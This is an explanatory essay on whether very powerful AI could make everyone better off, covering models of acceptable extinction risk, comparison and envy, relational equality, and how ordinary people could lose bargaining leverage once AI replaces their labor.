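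The principle compensates people for being exposed to the risk, whether or not the harm happens. The girl receives her share if AI goes well, but nothing if it kills her. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, only the survivors would be compensated. Paying everyone in advance would be somewhat better, but a girl who died a month later would have had little time to enjoy the money. The principle can therefore make a bad gamble good ex ante, but it can't make the people who die better off ex post.

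Bostrom and colleagues also warn against discouraging useful risks. If innovators had to pay for the dangers they impose but received no credit for the benefits they bring to others, their incentives could be worse than if they ignored both.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would be less like a sacrifice than one that killed one person in ten, because it would leave no survivors to benefit from a gamble that killed others. People can still object that the odds were bad, that nobody asked them, or that future generations would never exist.

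### How much risk is greater wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figures because he wants to show how the answer depends on the assumptions.

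He estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times the $40,000 that person consumes in a year. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, so they have more to lose. It is worth continuing to use AI as long as:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 10, so people should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast marginal utility falls, which Jones measures with a number called γ (gamma). If consumption doubles, a further dollar does half as much good when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3. Setting γ to 1 gives the logarithm from Drexler's model.

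| γ | Best length of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right-hand side falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so in all three cases it is best not to use AI at all.

When γ is greater than 1, there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be, however much someone consumes. With γ at 2, an average American's well-being is 6 on the model's scale and the ceiling is 7, so unlimited wealth would add only 1 unit. Leaving aside the growth that would happen anyway, she should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death, or about 14 percent, in exchange for that wealth.

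Someone who consumes a quarter as much as the average American has a well-being of 3, and the same calculation gives a limit of 57 percent. For someone who consumes four times the average, the limit is 3.6 percent. Jones likewise concludes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble their lives for higher living standards. A 10 percent risk of death in exchange for unlimited wealth would improve the prospects of the poor and average person but worsen those of the rich person. So even when everyone faces the same risk and receives the same prize, the gamble may not be an ex ante Pareto improvement.

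This is a problem for the argument from abundance. If people soon have enough, they lose little by sharing, but more wealth also can't make up for much risk of death. In a fuller version of Jones's model, the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI, while AI brings infinite consumption immediately. The highest acceptable risk is then 7.1 percent when γ is 2 and 2.6 percent when it is 3.

The limits are much higher if AI also helps people live longer, because additional years add to welfare even though there is a ceiling on how good each year can be. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and halves the death rate, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent when γ is 3.

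### How much risk is a longer life worth?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what would be best for people who are already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. Everyone alive will die without some medical breakthrough, and about 170,000 people die every day.

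His first model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, they face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of death) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent, so the result depends largely on the assumption that it would cure aging.

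People may care less about their thousandth year than about their fiftieth. Bostrom allows for this in a later model, using health research suggesting that the value of a lifespan rises with roughly the 0.74 power of its length. Applying this to the two lifespans above lowers the limit only to about 93 percent.

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 96 percent of people at random and give everyone else 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, so the launch would be an ex ante improvement for someone with average prospects, even though more than seven billion people would die. Most of us would find this monstrous, but it is hard to see how an ex ante test could rule it out if everyone started with the same prospects. Jones notes that his models also treat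 the death of 10 percent of the population like a 10 percent chance of extinction, although many people think the two are different.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at such odds. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and most of the paper considers what happens if people can wait while researchers make AI safer.

Suppose a launch now has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and a year of research would remove a tenth of that risk. Waiting a year improves each person's chance of surviving the launch by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die each year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so deaths during the wait reduce the average chance of survival by about 2 percentage points. The two effects nearly cancel, and the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* put the best delay at about eight months. With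 a starting risk of 50 percent, research saves more lives at first, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

These dates change with the assumptions. If research can't reduce a 50 percent risk, launching immediately is best under the first timing model. But someone who discounts future years by 3 percent annually and expects life to be no better after launch should never launch at that risk. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can work with the finished system. He therefore favors developing the technology quickly and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He adds that a badly designed pause could make things worse, for example by moving the work to less careful developers.

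Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper doesn't address consent. He thinks most people, if asked, would refuse even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but an ex ante argument has to account for such people. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is, or care about something other than the length of their own lives. For the average American in Jones's model, unlimited wealth is worth the risk if she believes it is 5 percent, but not if she believes it is 30 percent.

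Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Majority consent would be far better than letting a few companies decide. But a majority can't consent on behalf of the people it outvotes, who might include the girl in Azerbaijan.

### Who pays for waiting, and who pays for haste?

The best date also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable, secure people should, because they have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a later one.

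His formula shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose the launch's risk of killing everyone starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Suppose also, as in the paper, that each person's yearly risk of death stays constant until the launch. The best date for a woman who can expect to live 10 more years is then about four months from now, when the risk is still 48 percent. For a man who can expect to live 60 more years, it is almost 13 years from now, when the risk has fallen to 13 percent.

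| Expected years of life | No superintelligence | Launch in 4 months | Launch in almost 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 10 | 701 | 348 |
| Man | 60 | 720 | 996 |

Both the woman and the man have better prospects with either launch date than with no launch, so each date is an ex ante Pareto improvement over a world without superintelligence. But moving from one date to the other always makes one of them worse off in expectation. The later date gives the woman a 72 percent chance of dying before the launch, and the earlier date more than triples the man's risk from the launch. Any date in between gives each of them worse prospects than the date that suits them best.

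The two losses also look different after the fact. If the early launch fails, the man loses the 60 years he could have expected without AI. If the woman dies while waiting, she has lost nothing compared with that world, because she would have died then anyway. On the baseline that best fits the sacrifice objection, launching early can therefore sacrifice someone in a way that waiting can't. But she could answer that other people were ready to build something that might have saved her and a government stopped them. A maximizer would count both deaths alike.

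One way to choose a date is to give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom thinks this would usually favor an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have little time left. Someone could reply that a 70-year-old has already had a full life and a child has not, which favors waiting. Bostrom doubts this because he suspects that extra years in old age seem less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness. He also thinks the effects of people's concern for their families may roughly cancel, since a grandmother might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they might want to hurry for hers.

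Better medicine would do more to reduce the conflict. Bostrom estimates that if treatments developed without superintelligence slowed aging by 90 percent, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does today. The woman could then wait for a safer launch with less risk of dying first.

The argument so far counts only people who are already alive. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. A total utilitarian who counts future generations may have reason to wait far longer than anyone alive would want. Suppose waiting a century would lower the risk of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent, and a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Waiting would then save 10 billion expected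 lives, more than the number of people alive now. The utilitarian would wait, and almost everyone alive today would die before the AI was launched. None of them would be worse off than in a world without AI, but nearly all would have had far better prospects if the utilitarian had accepted the 2 percent risk.

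## Does falling behind others count as a loss?

Suppose a pharmacist earns twice the average income in her country. AI then doubles her income and multiplies the average by ten. She can buy twice as much as before, so by the tests used so far she has gained. But her income has gone from twice the average to two-fifths of it. If she minds this, or if people treat her differently because of it, she may have lost more than she gained.

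### Why can't growth raise everyone's rank?

The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) to help explain why rich societies found growth disappointing. He contrasted the material economy, where better technology can keep increasing output, with a positional economy of things such as Old Master paintings, leadership jobs and status symbols. Hirsch never clearly defined the term, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods whose supply can increase little, if at all, without a loss of quality.

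The American economist Robert Frank uses the term for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind. The two definitions cover different goods. Access to the seashore is positional for Hirsch because there is only so much of it, though people would enjoy the sea even if they never compared their beach with anyone else's. Factories can make as many smart suits as people want, but a suit is positional for Frank because it helps at a job interview only if it looks better than what the other applicants are wearing. The rest of this section uses the term in Frank's sense.

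Rank is positional on either definition. In a ranking of ten people, someone who moves from eighth place to third pushes five others down one place each, and no amount of wealth can change that. Tyssedal points out that competition for some of Hirsch's goods is less strict, since a pleasant suburb can usually fit a few more houses.

Hirsch expected people to want positional goods more as their material needs were met, so further growth would frustrate them. For example, when more people compete for leadership jobs, they all spend longer in education, but the number of jobs stays the same. Technology can make knowledge free without changing this. His son Donald recalls in *Note Biografiche*, a set of family reflections on Hirsch's work, that when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put its course materials online for everyone, it stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education.

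Nozick offers a more hopeful view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines a villager who makes 15 basketball shots out of 150 and thinks he is very good, because his neighbors make only one, until a professional player arrives. Nozick concludes that people judge their abilities by comparison, and that a society can reduce envy by offering many different things to be good at. Abundance could help, because people with more free time could take up chess, choral singing or beekeeping, and each activity would have its own stars. This might not console the pharmacist if everyone she knows cares more about money than about these activities.

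### Three ways to lose when others gain

Suppose a retired bus driver's pension stays the same while his neighbors become ten times richer. He may be unhappy because he envies their boats. Even if he doesn't envy them, they may outbid him for a flat near the park, so that his pension buys less than it did. He may also lose social standing, for example if the town council stops asking for his opinion.

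Higher prices are the easiest of these losses to fit into the argument from abundance. They lower the driver's real income, and more money can make up for that as long as what he wants is still for sale.

How much money a person needs to keep their social standing depends on what others have. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* that the ancient Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that in his own time a day laborer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Even a laborer with no wish to outdo anyone needed the shirt, because other people had come to expect it.

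### How much would comparison change the results?

A simple model adds other people's income to the logarithm used earlier:

well-being = ln(own income) − b × ln(average income)

Both incomes are adjusted for prices, so b measures the combined effect of envy and lost standing. If b is 0, only a person's own income matters, and if b is 1, only its ratio to the average matters.

Suppose average income grows G-fold, the number of people stays the same, and someone's share of total income becomes s times what it was. Her own income then grows by a factor of s × G, and the change in her well-being is:

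ln(s) + (1 − b) × ln(G)

She loses if s is less than 1 ÷ G^(1 − b). The table shows this threshold as a percentage of her former share.

| b | After 10-fold growth | After 75-fold growth | After 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 12% | 3.2% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 65% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After tenfold growth, the pharmacist's share fell to 20 percent of what it was. She gains only if b is less than about 0.3, so she has lost if b is 0.5.

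In Drexler's two-party model, a party whose share falls from half to a tenth still gains 5.30 in utility when total wealth grows a thousandfold. If b is 0.5, it gains 1.84, and if b is 0.9, it loses 0.92.

The same percentages show how much of the new total output it would take to keep everyone as well off as before. After 75-fold growth, as in Bostrom and colleagues' imagined economy, restoring everyone's old income would take 1.3 percent of output. Keeping everyone's well-being at its old level would take more, because people would need extra money to make up for being further behind. It would take about 12 percent if b is 0.5, which is still affordable, and 65 percent if b is 0.9.

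If b is 1, a person gains only when their share rises and loses whenever it falls. Shares always add up to 100 percent, so one person's share can rise only if someone else's falls. Growth could then never produce a Pareto improvement, and step 2 of the argument from abundance would be false no matter how rich the world became.

A maximizer would still divide income equally in this model, because moving money from one person to another doesn't change the average. But people who start above the average now need far more growth to gain from an equal division. Someone with 9.1 times the average income needed 9.1-fold growth before, but now needs 83-fold growth if b is 0.5 and almost four-billion-fold growth if b is 0.9.

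### Do people feel worse off when others earn more?

*Is more always better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998) describes a survey that asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. They could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, the survey went to 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health, and 48 percent of respondents chose the first world, where they would earn less but rank higher. In the model, anyone who makes that choice has a b above one-third.

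People mind falling behind more in some things than in others. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes a study in which a random sample of Swedes cared a lot about their relative position in income and cars, but much less about their relative position in leisure and car safety. If that is typical, b would be lower for gains in free time or safety than for gains in income.

People's answers about imaginary worlds may not predict what they would really do. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that people's actual choices show they want real income, not relative income. But Luttmer (2004), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, explains that most choices can't show which of the two people want. A worker who takes a better-paid job barely changes what everyone else earns, so her income and her rank both rise, and she would take the job whichever she cared about.

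Luttmer therefore used reported happiness. He matched American survey answers from 1987–88 and 1992–94 with estimated average earnings in each respondent's area, which typically had about 150,000 inhabitants. His main sample has 8,944 observations of married or cohabiting people, who rated their happiness from 1 to 7. In the version that best corrects for errors in reported income, doubling a household's income goes with a rise of about 0.25 points, and doubling its neighbors' earnings with a fall of about 0.19. The ratio of the second figure to the first implies a b of about 0.76. At that value, thousandfold growth would leave someone worse off if her share fell below about a fifth of its former level.

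The difference between the two effects is not statistically significant, so Luttmer's data can't rule out a b of 1. His simplest comparison, without other controls, gives effects of equal size.

Luttmer also tested other explanations. People with richer neighbors worried more about paying their bills and argued more about money with their spouses, so their lower reported happiness probably wasn't just a different use of the word "happy". Expensive housing didn't seem to be the cause either, since it should have hurt renters more than homeowners, who benefit when prices rise, and he found no such difference. The effect was stronger among people who often socialized with their neighbors, which comparison explains better than housing prices do. However, richer neighbors had no significant effect on people's health and no clear effect on depression. When Luttmer compared the same people at different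 times, the effect was about as large but only marginally significant.

Rich neighbors can also be an advantage, for example by paying for better parks and schools. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) uses American data from the polling company Gallup and finds that well-being is higher where people in the same ZIP code are richer, but lower where people in the wider metropolitan area are richer. So b depends on who the other people are and whether they share any of what they have, rather than being fixed by human nature.

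Norway provides a cleaner test because people's incomes became more visible without the incomes themselves changing. In 2001, tax records became easy to search online, so Norwegians could look up what their friends and colleagues earned. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and estimated that this widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29 percent and the life satisfaction gap by 21 percent. Higher prices can't explain the result, because publishing incomes doesn't raise rents. Poorer people may have envied what others earned, or they may have lost standing because others could see how little they earned. The wider gap doesn't show that Norwegians became less happy on average, because the rich may have gained as much as the poor lost.

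Since 2014, Norwegians have been able to see who looked up their tax records. The American Economic Association suggests this might discourage people from snooping on friends. If it does, a government can reduce some of the harm from comparison without redistributing anything.

### Has growth made rich countries happier?

If comparison mattered as much as Luttmer's simplest result implies, growth that raised everyone's income equally would make nobody happier. Research on the Easterlin paradox tests this prediction. The economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer countries are happier than poorer ones at any given time, but that countries don't seem to become happier as they grow richer over the long run.

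A b of 1 would explain why growth doesn't raise reported happiness. But it wouldn't explain why people in richer countries report being happier, unless people also compare themselves with foreigners. Growth might instead fail to raise reported happiness because people get used to wealth, or because they raise their standards for what they call a happy life. If they only raise their standards, growth has made them better off in a way that surveys miss.

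Economists still disagree about whether the Easterlin paradox exists. Discover's *The Squabble Resumes* quotes the economist Justin Wolfers, who calls it a "non-finding" and argues that failing to detect a relationship doesn't show that there is none. Easterlin replied that his critics mix long-term trends with booms and recessions, when income and happiness rise and fall together. Beja (2018), in *Testing the easterlin paradox*, accepts that the long-run effect of growth can be statistically significant but considers it practically zero. An Economics Observatory article reports no significant correlation between income growth and happiness growth in high-income countries from 2009 to 2019, though a decade is short for a claim about the long run. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, reviews more than fifty years of debate and describes the paradox as still controversial and often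 misunderstood.

Even an almost-zero effect may be enough for the argument from abundance. If b is 0.9, doubling everyone's income does very little, but multiplying it by a thousand does about as much for each person as doubling only her own income would.

However, none of this evidence comes from anything like thousandfold growth. In Luttmer's data, average earnings in a fairly rich area are about 30 percent higher than in a typical one. His estimates also stop making sense when extended that far. They imply that multiplying one household's income by a thousand would add about 2.5 points to its happiness, which would take an average household from about 5.6 to above 8 on a scale that stops at 7.

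Comparison could matter either more or less in a very rich world than it does today. Hirsch's argument suggests that it would matter more, because people who have every material comfort have little left to compete for except rank. But the bus driver might stop caring about his neighbors' boats once he had one of his own. The studies show that the pharmacist's complaint is probably real at today's incomes, but we can't use them to estimate b for people a thousand times as rich.

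### Should a maximizer ignore envy?

The economist John Harsanyi defended a version of utilitarianism based on people's preferences, but in his essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians try to satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill toward everyone, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

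If all of b came from envy, Harsanyi's rule would set it to zero, and the pharmacist would count as better off. The rule also seems to exclude the pleasure of looking down on people. A millionaire who is upset that his cleaner can now afford the same car has lost something he valued, but few people would want to compensate him.

Excluding envy is harder to defend if well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Envy is painful, and Bentham would have counted that pain like any other, so a maximizer that ignores it isn't maximizing total well-being. Luttmer says that someone could leave "spiteful" feelings out of the calculation on moral grounds, but that whether people have them is an empirical question.

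Critics of utilitarianism may be more willing than Bentham to leave envy out. Rawls assumes that the people who choose principles of justice don't envy each other, and Nozick doesn't think envy gives anyone a claim to another person's property. Neither would probably say that someone had been sacrificed merely because her neighbor got richer. So a defender of the argument from abundance can fairly set envy aside if she admits that she has changed what the maximizer counts.

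Another reason to set envy aside is what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection. Suppose growth would raise a fisherman from 10 to 20 and a banker from 20 to 200. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that blocking this growth would be better in at least one way, although both men would be poorer. The same view implies that if half of a population were blind, blinding everyone else would be an improvement in one respect. Many people find this absurd, because it is hard to see how a change can be better in any way if it is better for nobody.

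The levelling-down objection works only if the fisherman is better off with the growth. If b is 1, he is worse off, because average income rises more than sevenfold while his own only doubles. Blocking the growth would then help him. Anyone who uses the objection against him assumes that his complaint is not about his own well-being, which he disputes.

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift claim that levelling down can benefit people who have less of a positional good. If a company can no longer hire a better lawyer than the tenant it is suing, the tenant's lawyer becomes more useful to him, even though the lawyer is no better than before. Tyssedal argues that this general claim is false. At least where the prize is fixed, one person can benefit only if another loses out. Banning private tutors might help a poor student get a job, but it wouldn't create more jobs.

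### Is unequal standing more than envy?

Some egalitarians, known as relational egalitarians, don't object to unequal wealth as such. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argues that equality is about ending oppression and living together as equals, not about everyone having the same amount. Samuel Scheffler argues in *What Is Egalitarianism?* (2003) that equality is an ideal for human relationships, opposed to hierarchies of rank and status.

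Suppose one gardener works for a woman who is a thousand times richer than he is, but she waits in the same line at the clinic, sends her children to the same school, and sometimes loses arguments to him at town meetings. Another works for a man who is only ten times richer but expects him to step off the path when they meet. The second gardener has the stronger complaint, though the difference in wealth is much smaller, because his employer treats him as an inferior. He can object to that without envying his employer, and even while thinking that money has made the man ridiculous.

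Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences therefore doesn't rule out this complaint. Wanting others to treat you as an equal isn't antisocial, because equal treatment, unlike first place in a ranking, is something everyone can have at once.

Anderson's view gives a defender of the argument from abundance a better answer than dismissing every complaint as envy. It holds that people need enough to take part in society as equals, and that inequality above that level is much less troubling. AI-scale wealth could pay for that level many times over. But what people need for equal standing depends partly on what others have, as Smith's example of the linen shirt shows. If schools came to assume that every child had AI tutors and a private laboratory, a family that could afford only the tutors would have grounds for complaint other than envy, because their child would fall behind.

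Rawls also counts the social basis of self-respect among the most important things a society provides. He allows that envy can be excusable when inequality is so great that it damages people's self-respect. So on his version of the sacrifice objection, someone who became rich but lost the respect of others could have a serious complaint. Nozick would be less sympathetic, because people who freely choose to admire someone else instead of her have taken nothing that belonged to her.

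Relational equality is still difficult to combine with the claim that nobody loses. When the second gardener becomes rich enough to quit, his former employer loses the gardener's deference. A rule against lowering anyone's standing would protect the employer, and it would have protected every aristocracy. The defender needs to say that falling below others can be a loss that deserves compensation, but losing a position above them isn't. That is plausible, but it depends on a view about how people should treat each other, which a total of well-being doesn't include.

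### Could everyone get rich and keep their place?

Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* describes a future where everyone lives well but large differences in wealth remain, so nobody would have to lose rank. If a teacher has $50,000 and a surgeon has $500,000, thousandfold growth could bring them to $50 million and $500 million.

In the model, keeping the ratios between people's wealth the same leaves everyone's share unchanged, so everyone gains (1 − b) × ln(G) whenever b is less than 1. If b is exactly 1, nobody gains, but any other arrangement makes someone lose. Keeping the ratios the same also prevents some losses from higher prices. If everyone who bids for a house by the sea has a thousand times as much money, the price may rise a thousandfold, but the same people can still afford it.

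But keeping everyone's relative wealth wouldn't keep everyone's standing. The surgeon may care less about having ten times as much money as the teacher than about being the person frightened families trust. If machines operate better than she does, she loses that even with $500 million. Keeping everyone in their present place also offers little to people who dislike theirs. The teacher may still be treated as an inferior, and a relational egalitarian would see no merit in preserving that.

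It would also be difficult to carry out. The owners of successful AI companies would see their shares of the world's wealth rise, so others' shares would fall unless governments taxed almost all of the owners' extra gains. Governments would also have to pay the surgeon ten times as much as the teacher forever, even if neither of them worked. Many people who would accept a large gap between a surgeon and a teacher today would find it much harder to accept if the surgeon no longer performed surgery.

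A maximizer would have no reason to preserve the ratios either. In the model, it would give the teacher and the surgeon $275 million each. If b is 0.5, both would be far better off than they were at the start, although the surgeon would have lost her lead. The maximizer would divide the money equally even if b is 0.95, which would leave the surgeon worse off than she was at the start.

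## Can people gain income but lose power?

The teacher and the surgeon who receive $275 million each would be richer than almost anyone alive today, but they would have no means of defending what they had. They did not earn the money, and the maximizer that pays them doesn't depend on them for anything. If the payments stopped, they couldn't go on strike, because machines do their old jobs, and they couldn't refuse to pay taxes, because they no longer produce anything to tax.

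Bargaining leverage is the ability to get better terms by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. Ordinary people have some today because employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and politicians need votes. If AI can do what people now do, people's incomes could rise while their leverage falls.

### What can ordinary people withhold?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and these systems also need people to run. The second reason may matter more, but it is easy to miss because every known society has needed people.

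Labor is the clearest case. About 60 percent of American output goes to labor, so most companies can't operate for long if their workers strike. Wages also pay for much of what companies sell. A worker replaced by AI can no longer strike, and unless she has another source of money, she can't threaten a boycott either.

A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them prosperous. It also needs most of them to pay voluntarily, because it can't coerce everyone at once. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government would need to keep those companies productive instead.

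Even dictators need people to staff their police and armies. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this restrains them in two ways. They can't badly mistreat the families their soldiers come from, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would remove both restraints.

In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine borrow an ancient example of how weapons affect leverage. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron was common enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, and economic inequality fell. On this account, ordinary people gained influence when rulers needed more of them to fight.

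AI could make elections matter less even if everyone keeps the vote. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The power of the vote also depends partly on the other kinds of leverage. A president who ignores an election result today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who disobey. Automated factories and an automated army would make those risks much smaller.

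These losses can reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying for laws that let them replace more. The government could respond by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, as in the schemes for compensating displaced workers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the government could then withhold this income from citizens, who would have less to withhold in return.

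In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer, but they gradually lose their influence over the economy and the government. In the more extreme version, people can no longer meet their basic needs.

Drago and Laine describe a similar process as a problem of incentives. In their view, powerful organizations look after people who bring them money or affect their hold on power. These incentives weaken once AI supplies the money and protects the power. For example, parents may still want human teachers for their children, but a government that will never tax those children's wages gains little by paying for schools.

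### How much is people's cooperation worth?

A simple model of bargaining shows how workers can lose while output soars. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution on which each side gets what it could have had alone, its fallback, plus half of whatever the two sides gain by cooperating. (The equal split assumes that each side cares only about how much money it gets.)

Suppose workers could make 30 on their own farms and in their own workshops, and owners could make 10 without workers. Together they produce 100. Cooperating adds 60, so the workers get 30 + 30 = 60 and the owners get 10 + 30 = 40. The same result follows from a formula:

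workers' income = ½ × (workers' fallback + what owners lose if workers leave)

Here the owners would lose 90, the difference between 100 and 10, and half of 30 + 90 is 60.

Now AI raises output to 1,000, but the owners can make 990 of it without workers, so the workers add only 10. The workers' fallback drops to 5 because their farms and workshops can't compete with the machines. Their income is half the sum of 5 and 10, or 7.5, so they lose seven-eighths of their income while the economy grows tenfold. The table adds three variations.

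| | Output | Owners' fallback | Workers' fallback | Workers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| After AI | 1,000 | 990 | 5 | 7.5 |
| After AI, with ten times more output | 10,000 | 9,990 | 5 | 7.5 |
| After AI, if workers still add a tenth of output | 1,000 | 900 | 5 | 52.5 |
| After AI, if voters tax what the machines make alone at 20% | 1,000 | 792 | 203 | 205.5 |

Further growth doesn't help the workers if their contribution stays at 10. If their contribution stays at a tenth of output, they get 52.5, and they would get about 500 if output grew tenfold again. They would break even by adding 115 of the 1,000. So the example depends heavily on how completely AI replaces people. It is more pessimistic than Restrepo's model, in which total wages end up at least as high as before AGI.

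The last row shows that votes can replace labor as a source of leverage. A 20 percent tax gives the workers 198 of the 990 that the machines produce alone, whether or not anyone wants to hire the workers. Losing economic leverage would therefore do little harm to people who were sure to keep their political power.

### Why would the owners keep a promise?

Before AI arrives, workers can still strike against it or vote to ban it, so the owners have a reason to offer them something. Suppose the owners promise to pay the workers 120 a year once AI is running. The workers would then have twice their old income and the owners would have 880, 22 times their old income, so both sides should want this deal.

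But once AI is running, the owners can have 992.5 instead of 880 by breaking the promise, and the workers can do nothing about it. Workers who foresee this won't believe the promise, and they may try to stop a change that could have made everyone richer. This is a commitment problem, an idea central to the work that won Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In its account of that work, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explains that such problems can block reforms even when everyone would gain from them.

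*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses the same idea to explain why rich elites gave poor people the vote. In its model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, perhaps because they are badly organized the rest of the time. The elite shares its wealth when it fears a revolution and stops when the danger passes.

Suppose a poor person has an income of 10 a year without a transfer from the elite and 20 with one. A successful revolution would destroy a good deal but leave him with 15 every year from then on. He cares nine-tenths as much about each year as about the year before. If threats arise in one year out of five, his income, including the elite's payments, is worth as much to him as a steady 12.8 a year, so he revolts. If threats arise in three years out of five, it is worth as much as a steady 16.4, so he does not revolt.

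So the elite can buy off people who are often dangerous, but has to give the vote to people who rarely are. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. The vote solves the commitment problem because poor people can set next year's tax themselves and don't have to trust the elite's promise. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) later wrote that political institutions determine who will have power in the future as well as who benefits today.

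AI could undermine this solution in two ways. If automated police can defeat any revolt, the poor never threaten the elite, and the elite in the model pays them nothing. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen but think it is hard to exclude people once they have votes and parties. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, they note that Latin America has had many military coups aimed at reducing redistribution. If AI makes it easy to exclude people, the vote becomes another promise that the elite can break.

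The owners face a similar problem. The workers might promise to collect only 120 from them in taxes, but a majority that can do that can also collect 500. Owners who don't trust the voters have a reason to weaken democracy before AI wealth arrives.

How worrying this is depends on why elites shared power. Besides fear of revolution, Acemoglu and Robinson consider three explanations: that the elite's values changed, that rival factions wanted new supporters, and that the middle class pushed for reform. They think all three contributed, but that fear of revolution mattered most when Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave the vote to the poor. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927, as their theory would predict, though by then Britain had also fought a world war. If changing values mattered more than they think, people might keep their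 rights after losing their leverage.

There is a similar debate about why ordinary people gained secure property rights. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) describes the threat of revolution as perhaps the leading explanation, and explores another, that elites wanted ordinary people to invest. Neither motive would last long in an economy where elites didn't fear ordinary people and had no use for their investments.

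### Would people let it happen?

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* one of the smarter ones he has seen, but he is far from convinced. He asks when humans were ever in control. This is a fair question about humanity as a whole, which has never steered its culture or economy very deliberately. But people can have leverage without control. A nurse doesn't run the health system, but her hospital treats her better than it otherwise might because she would be hard to replace.

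In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios show society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit the feedback that usually slows or reverses a change. In his view, people would notice what was happening, form coalitions and fight back, perhaps before the most advanced AI existed. He cites a military historian who compares technology to an open door that people can choose not to walk through.

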